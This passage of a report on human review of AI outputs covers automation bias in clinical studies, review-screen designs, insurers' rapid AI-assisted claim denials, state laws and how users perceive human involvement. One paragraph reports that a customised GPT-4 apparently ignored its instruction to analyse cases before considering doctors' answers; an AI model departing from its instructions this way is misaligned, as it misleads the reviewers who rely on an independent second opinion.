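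Doctors given only sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. For the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Some doctors never consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

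Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. It therefore measures the total harm of replacing good advice with bad, but not how much of that harm comes from deferring to the AI. For example, if doctors would diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 90% with good advice, those who recognised and ignored bad advice would still score 20 points lower than those who received good advice.

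The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated diagnostic study that measured the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what it was without AI. So at least some of the errors in such experiments come from clinicians following wrong advice, rather than from mistakes they would have made anyway.

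In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average of three other language models' ratings. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, but the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. The rating would also not flag a mistake that all the models share.

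### Estimates of tumour cells

In both ChatGPT trials, different doctors saw different advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, instead compared each expert's judgement with and without AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 small tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first did this alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

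The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer at a rate of about 7% after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates measure something different from the two-thirds of errors that doctors missed in patient messages. They count only correct judgements that experts changed after seeing wrong advice, and leave out cases in which the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start.

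Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency. Experts do not always give the same answer when they judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, and no group did the second round without AI.

Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts relied more on the AI when they had less time, so a wrong figure shifted their estimates more.

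Rosbach and colleagues also studied anchoring on the AI's figure. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI estimate − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI suggests 50% and the final answer is 40%, the weight given to the AI's figure is 0.5. A weight of zero means the pathologist ignored the AI, and one means they adopted its figure. The researchers used a statistical model based on a similar idea and found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's first estimate did.

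That much influence can be reasonable. Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are about equally good and err independently, and earlier research suggests that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The influence is harmful when an expert gives a bad figure the same weight as a good one. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a result is poor evidence that they worked it out independently.

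### Blood clots in 32,501 scans

Radiologists at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, did much better than these experiments would suggest. The network used software from Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on scans taken between September 2021 and February 2023. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes the results, which were published in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, and specialist chest radiologists who examined the disagreements sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

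The radiologists were right about equally often when they rejected the AI's findings and when they found clots it had missed. The specialists agreed with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where the radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the AI, and in 89.8% of cases where the radiologist had found a clot that the AI missed. Respiratory Therapy reports that 483 clots, or 15% of all confirmed cases, were found only because a radiologist was involved.

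The radiologists' record looked weaker when the researchers first presented the study at a conference in 2024. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reported that the AI had been right in 163 of 708 disagreements, or 23%, compared with 11.3% in the published study. The news reports don't explain the change, but its size suggests that even specialists find some of these scans hard to judge.

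The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites the study as evidence that people help in the rare, hard cases that a machine gets wrong. The study supports this for clots at Northwell, but it does not show how often the software and the radiologist both missed such a case.

### What disagreements can and cannot show

A radiologist and an AI that are both wrong about whether a clot is present must have given the same answer, so a study of only their disagreements excludes those scans. The figures in the table come from applying the published percentages to about 700 disagreements.

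| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | They agree | About 80 scans |
| AI wrong | About 620 scans | They agree, number unknown |

The radiologists corrected about 620 of the AI's errors and introduced about 80, leaving about 540 fewer errors than if the AI's results had been released unread. Scans that both the AI and the radiologists got wrong don't affect this figure, because they would have been wrong without a radiologist too. Even with the 2024 count, the net reduction would be 382. The radiologists wrongly overrode about 80 of the AI's nearly 32,000 correct results, or about 0.25%.

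The share of AI errors that radiologists caught depends on how many scans both they and the AI got wrong, which is unknown. If there were no such scans, the radiologists caught every AI error. If there were 100, they caught 620 of 720 AI errors, or 86%. If there were 620, they caught half.

The same gap affects the claim that radiologists who had seen the AI's result found 99.2% of clots. With about 3,200 confirmed clots, that leaves roughly 26 misses. Radiologists wrongly rejected about that many clots that the AI had flagged, so the calculation seems to leave out any clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed. If both missed 100 clots, the true figure would be about 96%.

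The study also cannot show how the AI affected the radiologists' attention. They knew its result when they read the scan, so a radiologist who would have found a small clot without the AI may have missed it because the software had flagged nothing, and the case would appear in the data as an agreement. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the study, told the conference that it was not a study of diagnostic accuracy and could not fully measure the AI's influence on the radiologists.

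Researchers can find shared errors only if they establish the right answer for every scan, including those on which everyone agreed. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared results from three hospitals with such a reference standard. The AI alone made 43 errors and radiologists alone made 29. Together they made seven, including missed clots in two patients. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms and the radiologists' were mostly misses, so each could correct many of the other's.

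Whether the AI or the radiologists do better also varies from place to place. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, the AI missed 23 of 717 clots, while the radiologists missed 60 in their original reports. The AI also raised fewer false alarms. This is nearly the reverse of Northwell's result, although both studies examined only the cases where the AI and the radiologists disagreed. A hospital can't tell from either study how its own radiologists would compare with its software.

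### Fewer objections over time

Disagreement rates are also hard to interpret when they change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced clot-detection software between 2019 and 2022. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

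The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned the flags were usually right and wrongly overrode fewer of them, or that they checked less carefully and caught fewer false alarms. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the software arrived, which is evidence against a disaster, but a modest rise in unnecessary treatment might not affect those rates noticeably.

Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over its alerts, a rough sign of engagement. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who seldom did it and among those who did it most often. A manager could not tell these two groups apart by their agreement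 rate alone, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and the second examined its findings closely.

Later scans offer limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had overruled the AI and diagnosed a clot, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

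### Why the tasks gave such different results

Radiologists looking for a clot read the scan whether or not the AI has flagged it, so they can see evidence the AI missed. At Northwell, they found 483 clots that the software had not flagged. Doctors in the patient-message simulation had much more difficulty noticing that the AI had left out a dangerous condition, and 15 of 20 failed to flag the child's emergency.

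The doctors had evidence too, since the signs were in the patient's message. But they also had a finished reply about stomach viruses, so they were improving a text instead of working out what was wrong with the child. A doctor could make that text warmer and clearer without considering whether the child had a stomach virus. So omissions seem hard to catch mainly when the reviewer starts from the AI's answer and has no separate reason to search the evidence.

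*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. This may explain why doctors missed the outdated vaccination advice, since to catch it they had to know the current advice or look it up. It doesn't explain why at least 13 of 20 also missed the misspelt medication, which they could have checked in seconds. Presumably nothing made them suspect an error, so they didn't check.

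Fluent writing may make clinicians less suspicious. A clot-detection tool gives a yes or no and marks the place to look, whereas a well-phrased reply gives no sign of which sentence is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. Biro's simulation didn't test it either, because all its drafts were fluent.

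Clinicians sometimes miss AI errors even when the evidence is in view. The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

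These radiologists could examine the whole image, as Northwell's could, but the studies differed in other ways. Suspicion is a matter of degree, so a radiologist who would have chosen one category can talk themselves into the next. That is harder with a clot in a major artery. Northwell's radiologists agreed with the AI most often on acute clots and those in central arteries, which are also the most dangerous. Dratsch's AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, with errors chosen by the researchers, while Northwell's radiologists faced whatever errors the software made, some of which may have been obvious to a person.

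A clinic can use these differences to decide which messages are safe to answer with an AI draft. A reply about opening hours or a routine refill contains little that a doctor could miss. If a message describes new symptoms, the clinic could have a nurse or doctor read it and decide how urgent it is before any draft appears.

### Skill after routine use of AI

A reviewer can catch an AI's errors only while they can still do the work themselves, and a colonoscopy study raised the possibility that this ability declines quickly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after using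 it routinely.

One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and no comparison centres went without AI over the same period. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, although detection still declined after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have searched less thoroughly because of the heavier workload rather than AI.

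Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may still be able to recognise an adenoma but have fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to mark it. That habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, for example through regular sessions without the AI. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether their detection rate recovered.

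Later writing on loss of skill is more argument than measurement. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people need practice to stay competent at overseeing AI, and that AI takes this practice away. It recommends that people regularly work without the system, much as pilots fly without autopilot. The argument seems strongest for people who now only check finished output, such as doctors who no longer write replies. Radiologists who read every scan in full still get the practice, unless they let the software direct their attention.

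An August 2026 article in Medical Economics names loss of skill as one reason adding a human check can worsen results when the AI is better than the person. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Doctors who had always been worse than the AI would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined. Researchers have to test the same people without AI over time to measure a decline.

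Reviewers may also learn to make the same mistakes as an AI. In an experiment by Vicente et al. (2025), people classified cases with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about some of them. They made more errors on those cases than people who had worked without it, and still did after the researchers removed the AI. A hospital that trains junior doctors alongside one AI system could therefore end up with reviewers who miss its errors because they would make the same ones. Checking only the cases where they disagreed with the AI would not reveal the problem.

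## Giving reviewers the time, information and authority to disagree

In the patient-message simulation, the doctors who missed a child's emergency saw a finished AI reply before they had thought about the case. A deployer can instead withhold the AI's output until the reviewer has formed a view. The deployer also decides what the output shows, how many cases each reviewer gets, and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI.

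### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice with 199 online workers.

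Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photos of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows the results for picking out the ingredient.

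| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other.

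Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so forcing must have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table gives a drop of five percentage points, from 72% to 67%, compared with a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. If the AI made 10 errors in 1,000 cases, forcing would lead reviewers to get about two more of those ten right and about 50 more of the other 990 wrong. Experienced loan officers would presumably reject fewer correct recommendations than online workers estimating carbohydrates. Still, a forced pause makes most sense for cases that selective review has already picked out, where errors are common.

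Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not significantly harder or less appealing. The people who most liked and trusted the system did worst when it was wrong, so a deployer that picks the review screen its staff prefer may pick the one that lets the most errors through. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only participants who enjoy mental effort improved significantly with the forcing designs.

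*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, found no measurable benefit from having doctors make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion. The 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Deciding first took 688 seconds a case instead of 631, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

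The trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it was usually a good idea. The results therefore don't show whether deciding first helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes. But deciding first does have a practical advantage, because it lets a deployer see what the AI changed, which it can't do if it stores only final decisions. After the doctors who had decided first saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

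The second opinion may have been weaker because the doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it appears from the transcripts that it did not. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat the reviewer's mistake. A deployer can avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and withholding the result until the reviewer has decided.

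Delaying the AI's output can have a similar effect to asking reviewers for a decision first. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, the AI's recommendation appeared partway through a countdown. Some participants said that a recommendation that conflicted with their first decision made them think again. But in about a third of cases, participants answered before the recommendation arrived and so decided without AI, which is a poor result if the AI is better than they are.

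Forcing reviewers to consider alternatives can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who stop paying attention to prompts they see too often. A loan officer who has to tick "I have considered alternatives" 80 times a day will probably soon tick the box without considering any.

### Using a second person instead of a second thought

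People who decide first also tend to keep their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having one person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding only if they disagree. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and fake-review detection, and compared it with showing people the AI's advice.

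The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each method then reached the right answer.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same person reconsiders after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person decides without seeing the AI's advice | 71% | 47% |

The second person did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the second person often sided with it. A lender that wants the fewest total errors might adopt the method, while a hospital most worried about missing a serious AI error might do better with ordinary advice.

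The method also needs more staff. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, so 10,000 cases would take 12,200 to 14,900 human judgements. A deployer could limit staffing costs by having junior staff judge every case and senior staff review only the disagreements. Accuracy rose considerably when the second person was a strong performer.

### What the reviewer sees

Many deployers add an explanation to the AI's output so that the reviewer can judge whether the output is sound. This works if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier studies found no benefit because they mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took nearly as much effort as finding the answer. In its own experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze. When the maze was difficult, tracing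 a suggested route was much quicker than finding one, and explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports similar results for finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, two tasks whose answers are fairly easy to check. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more, although the researchers had expected partial ones to make people think harder. For tasks like these, a deployer has little reason to hide useful information to make reviewers think harder.

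Explanations can do harm when reviewers can judge only whether they sound reasonable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The most persuasive explanations also took the longest to deal with, which would add to the deployer's costs.

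The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Overly technical explanations could also increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the output themselves.

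A loan officer needs to see the evidence next to the model's claim. If the model puts an applicant's income at €3,200 a month, the screen can show that figure beside the payslip line it came from. The officer can compare them in seconds, and will notice if the payslip includes a one-off bonus. A paragraph describing the applicant's "signs of financial stress" takes longer to read and gives the officer nothing to compare.

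A confidence score is of limited use to reviewers. In the meal experiment, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A score may help a reviewer identify which cases deserve more time, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

The wording of an AI's output also affects how readily people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, such as a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. Changing the wording costs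 little and adds no delay. But people may also give less weight to good advice, so flags suit systems whose recommendations the deployer has reason to doubt.

### Seconds per denial

A well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. The best-known allegations that reviewers had too little time come from health insurance in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checks whether Cigna accepts a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. When it found a mismatch, a company doctor signed the denial. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

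Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said PxDx did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not examined them.

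Cigna's better defence is that some denials follow from a fixed rule. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor would reach the same result even after three minutes on the file. But then the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of medical judgement. It would be more honest to tell the patient that a rule produced the denial, and to have doctors review only the cases where the patient's history could change the answer.

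Proper review takes far more staff. At three minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 denials in the report would have taken 15,000 hours, or the full working time of about 47 doctors for two months. At 30 seconds each, it would have taken 2,500 hours. At the reported pace of 1.2 seconds each, it took 100 hours.

An insurer with only 83 hours of review time could spend three minutes on each of about 1,670 cases. It would have to approve the rest without review or have its system propose fewer denials. Either option would mean paying more in claims, which helps explain the appeal of the 30-second review. The shorter review lets the insurer keep its full number of denials and still say that a doctor saw each one.

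### UnitedHealth and the new state laws

A lawsuit against another American insurer, UnitedHealth, alleges that software replaced doctors' judgement. The families of two deceased patients filed it in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for older patients' care against their doctors' advice, in private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care.

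In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The lawsuit's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate, is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate across all denials is probably well below 90%. But the company could not use the low number of appeals as evidence that its denials were sound, since many of these patients were old, ill and recently out of hospital.

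Some states require a clinician's own judgement. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

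Signing 50 denials at once would be hard to reconcile with either law. But neither sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would need other evidence to conclude that a 30-second review was not a real one. Both laws also let insurers approve care automatically, so an insurer can reduce its review costs by proposing fewer denials. This incentive is sensible because a wrongful denial usually harms the patient more than a wrongful approval harms the insurer.

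State insurance laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely keeps those laws from applying to health plans that employers fund themselves and to private Medicare plans like those in the UnitedHealth case. But Medicare's rules require its private plans to base medical necessity decisions on each patient's circumstances.

### Caps on cases and bans on batch approval

One proposal is to limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the underlying constraint as

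*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time each needs, and *C* the reviewer time available. If an organisation exceeds the limit, some outputs go unread or each gets less attention. Hiring helps for a limited period. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the amount of work that enters review, and measuring it by features such as length and number of references, because a 120-page file takes longer than a ten-page one.

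The argument is purely theoretical, and Naito developed it for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit documents. An insurer has more control because it can set its system to propose fewer denials. But the point about measuring work applies to any reviewer. A cap of 100 cases a day protects a claims examiner with simple files but does little for one whose files are complicated, so a cap on expected reading hours would be fairer.

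The evidence for capping daily cases is indirect. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Time pressure made the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues rely more on the AI. Its figure had a weight of 0.48 in their final estimates with a time limit and 0.41 without one. These studies suggest that reviewers with less time do worse work, but they don't show how many cases a day is too many.

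One part of American medicine already caps how many cases a reviewer can handle. Federal rules allow a laboratory technician to examine at most 100 cervical-smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which comes to just under five minutes a slide. An insurer could likewise limit how many denials each reviewer handles and how quickly. It would need its own trial to find the right limit, for example by giving some reviewers 60 cases a day and others 120, then comparing how many known errors each group caught.

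Another proposal is to ban batch approval, so that a reviewer must open each case before signing it. This would rule out the practice the former Cigna doctor described, and it is easy to enforce in software. It is weak protection by itself, because a reviewer under pressure can open and close 50 files in a couple of minutes. A minimum time on each screen would slow reviewers down, but they could spend that time answering email. In the meal experiment, people still followed almost half of the AI's wrong suggestions when they used forcing designs, one of which was a 30-second wait.

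The ban also needs an exception for decisions that benefit the person affected. If a system recommends paying 500 small claims in full, making a doctor open each one would delay the payments and prevent little harm.

### What it costs a reviewer to disagree

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a wrong output if disagreeing puts them at a disadvantage. Overriding an AI usually takes longer than agreeing with it, because the reviewer has to gather evidence and write reasons. Suppose a claims examiner has a target of 160 cases in an eight-hour day, an average of three minutes each, and an override takes 15 minutes. Ten overrides take two and a half hours, leaving 2.2 minutes for each of the other 150 cases. The examiner can rush those cases, miss the target or override less often. The target therefore discourages careful work, even if the employer's written policy encourages disagreement.

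The simplest remedy is to exclude time spent on overrides from reviewers' targets. A deployer could also require a short reason for approvals, so that approving a decision involves paperwork just as overriding it does. But if each reason is one sentence and takes 20 seconds to write, 10,000 approvals would take about 56 more hours.

Some targets require reviewers to agree with the software. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline or dismissal. If the report is right, staff had almost no discretion, since 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, anyone who extended one patient's stay would have had to shorten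 another's.

Managers can discourage overrides without a numerical target. The EDPS describes a system that Poland's job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Colorado counts a written power to override as evidence of real review, but in Poland a written power would not have shown whether a job centre let its advisers use it.

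The deployer's finances can also work against disagreement. An insurer pays the claim when its reviewer overturns a denial, but the patient pays if the reviewer wrongly lets the denial stand and the patient doesn't appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal one type of PxDx denial. If 100 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, the insurer would learn of five errors and keep the money from the other 95. It would have little financial reason to want its reviewers to catch more errors, so outside checks on a sample of its denials would probably achieve more than further training for its reviewers.

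Paying reviewers for accuracy can help. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people given AI advice were more likely to override it, and were more accurate, when money was at stake. The small, hard-to-win bonus in the greenhouse-gas experiment made no difference, so the size of the reward and the chance of earning it probably matter. To pay for accuracy, a deployer also has to know which decisions were right, which in practice means using seeded errors. Paying per override would be easier, but it would reward needless overrides.

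The same experiments suggest an easier change, which is to let reviewers pass on cases they are unsure about. Without AI advice or money at stake, people declined to answer about 35% of the time. With advice, they declined only 1% of the time, or 7% when money was also at stake. A review screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons gives reviewers no way to say they are unsure. If a third button sent the case to a colleague, and using it did not count against the reviewer's target, a claims examiner who was unsure about a denial would not have to choose between signing it and overruling the system alone.

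## What users gain and lose when a person is involved

When a deployer gives reviewers time and authority, it pays more in wages and users wait longer for an answer. Those users may get fewer errors, or only the impression that someone looked at their case. Much of the research on how users see human review measures that impression rather than the number of errors.

### Saying, relying and accepting

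When researchers report that people trust a service more, they may mean that people say they trust it, for instance by rating a doctor's advice as reliable. They may instead mean that people rely on it, for instance by taking the recommended tablets without asking anyone else, or that people accept a decision that goes against them, such as a refused loan, without appealing or complaining.

People can use an AI system or accept its decisions without trusting it. A customer can call a bank's chatbot useless and still use it every evening because the phone line is closed. An applicant can accept a refusal because an appeal would take six weeks. A deployer deciding whether human review is worth the delay therefore needs to check whether a study measured trust, use or acceptance, and whether any trust was deserved.

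### The same medical advice under three labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested whether a doctor's involvement changes how people see identical advice. They ran one online experiment with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and another with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking and received a reply.

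The researchers told a third of the participants that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had worked with AI. In the second experiment, they told the last group that a doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's replies, which is a form of human review. This was roughly true for all three groups, because the researchers had generated the replies with ChatGPT and a doctor had checked them.

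People rated medical advice as more reliable and more empathetic when the label named only a doctor than when it named AI, either alone or with a doctor. In the first experiment, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher for the doctor label than for the AI label, which is a small effect. If one person saw the doctor label and another saw the AI label, the first would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. The gap between the doctor label and the combined label was 0.29, so adding a doctor to the AI label did not make the advice seem more reliable. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the advice under either label that mentioned AI.

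These findings reflect what people said about advice to a fictional patient. The closest measure of behaviour was a button that saved a link to the service that supposedly produced the replies. In the second experiment, 19.3% of participants saved the link under the doctor's label, 18.5% under the AI label and 22.9% under the combined label, and chance could explain these differences. The combined-label group gave the reviewed AI advice lower ratings but was at least as interested in trying the service.

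Telling people that a doctor uses AI may lower their opinion of the doctor more than a doctor's involvement raises their opinion of the AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment, 1,276 adults judged a doctor whose description either said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description did not mention AI and between 3.15 and 3.32 when it did. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses, so participants seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what the doctor used it for.

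The wording may still help. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that the human would still make the decisions. A clinic might therefore inspire more confidence by writing that a named doctor chose the treatment and used AI to draft the letter than by writing "AI-generated, reviewed by a doctor". This would be honest only if the doctor had really chosen the treatment.

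The content of advice can matter more than its source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, attributed advice to a licensed nurse or to one of two AI sources. People found the nurse more credible, but whether the advice matched their intuition made a bigger difference. Intuition is a poor safeguard, because people will accept a wrong answer that sounds right, whatever its stated source, and may reject a correct one that surprises them.

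Who professionals think wrote something may also influence them. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, licensed mental-health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing its source. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Some may have guessed "expert" because they liked the advice, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments that assigned labels at random.

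### Job applicants who chose the AI

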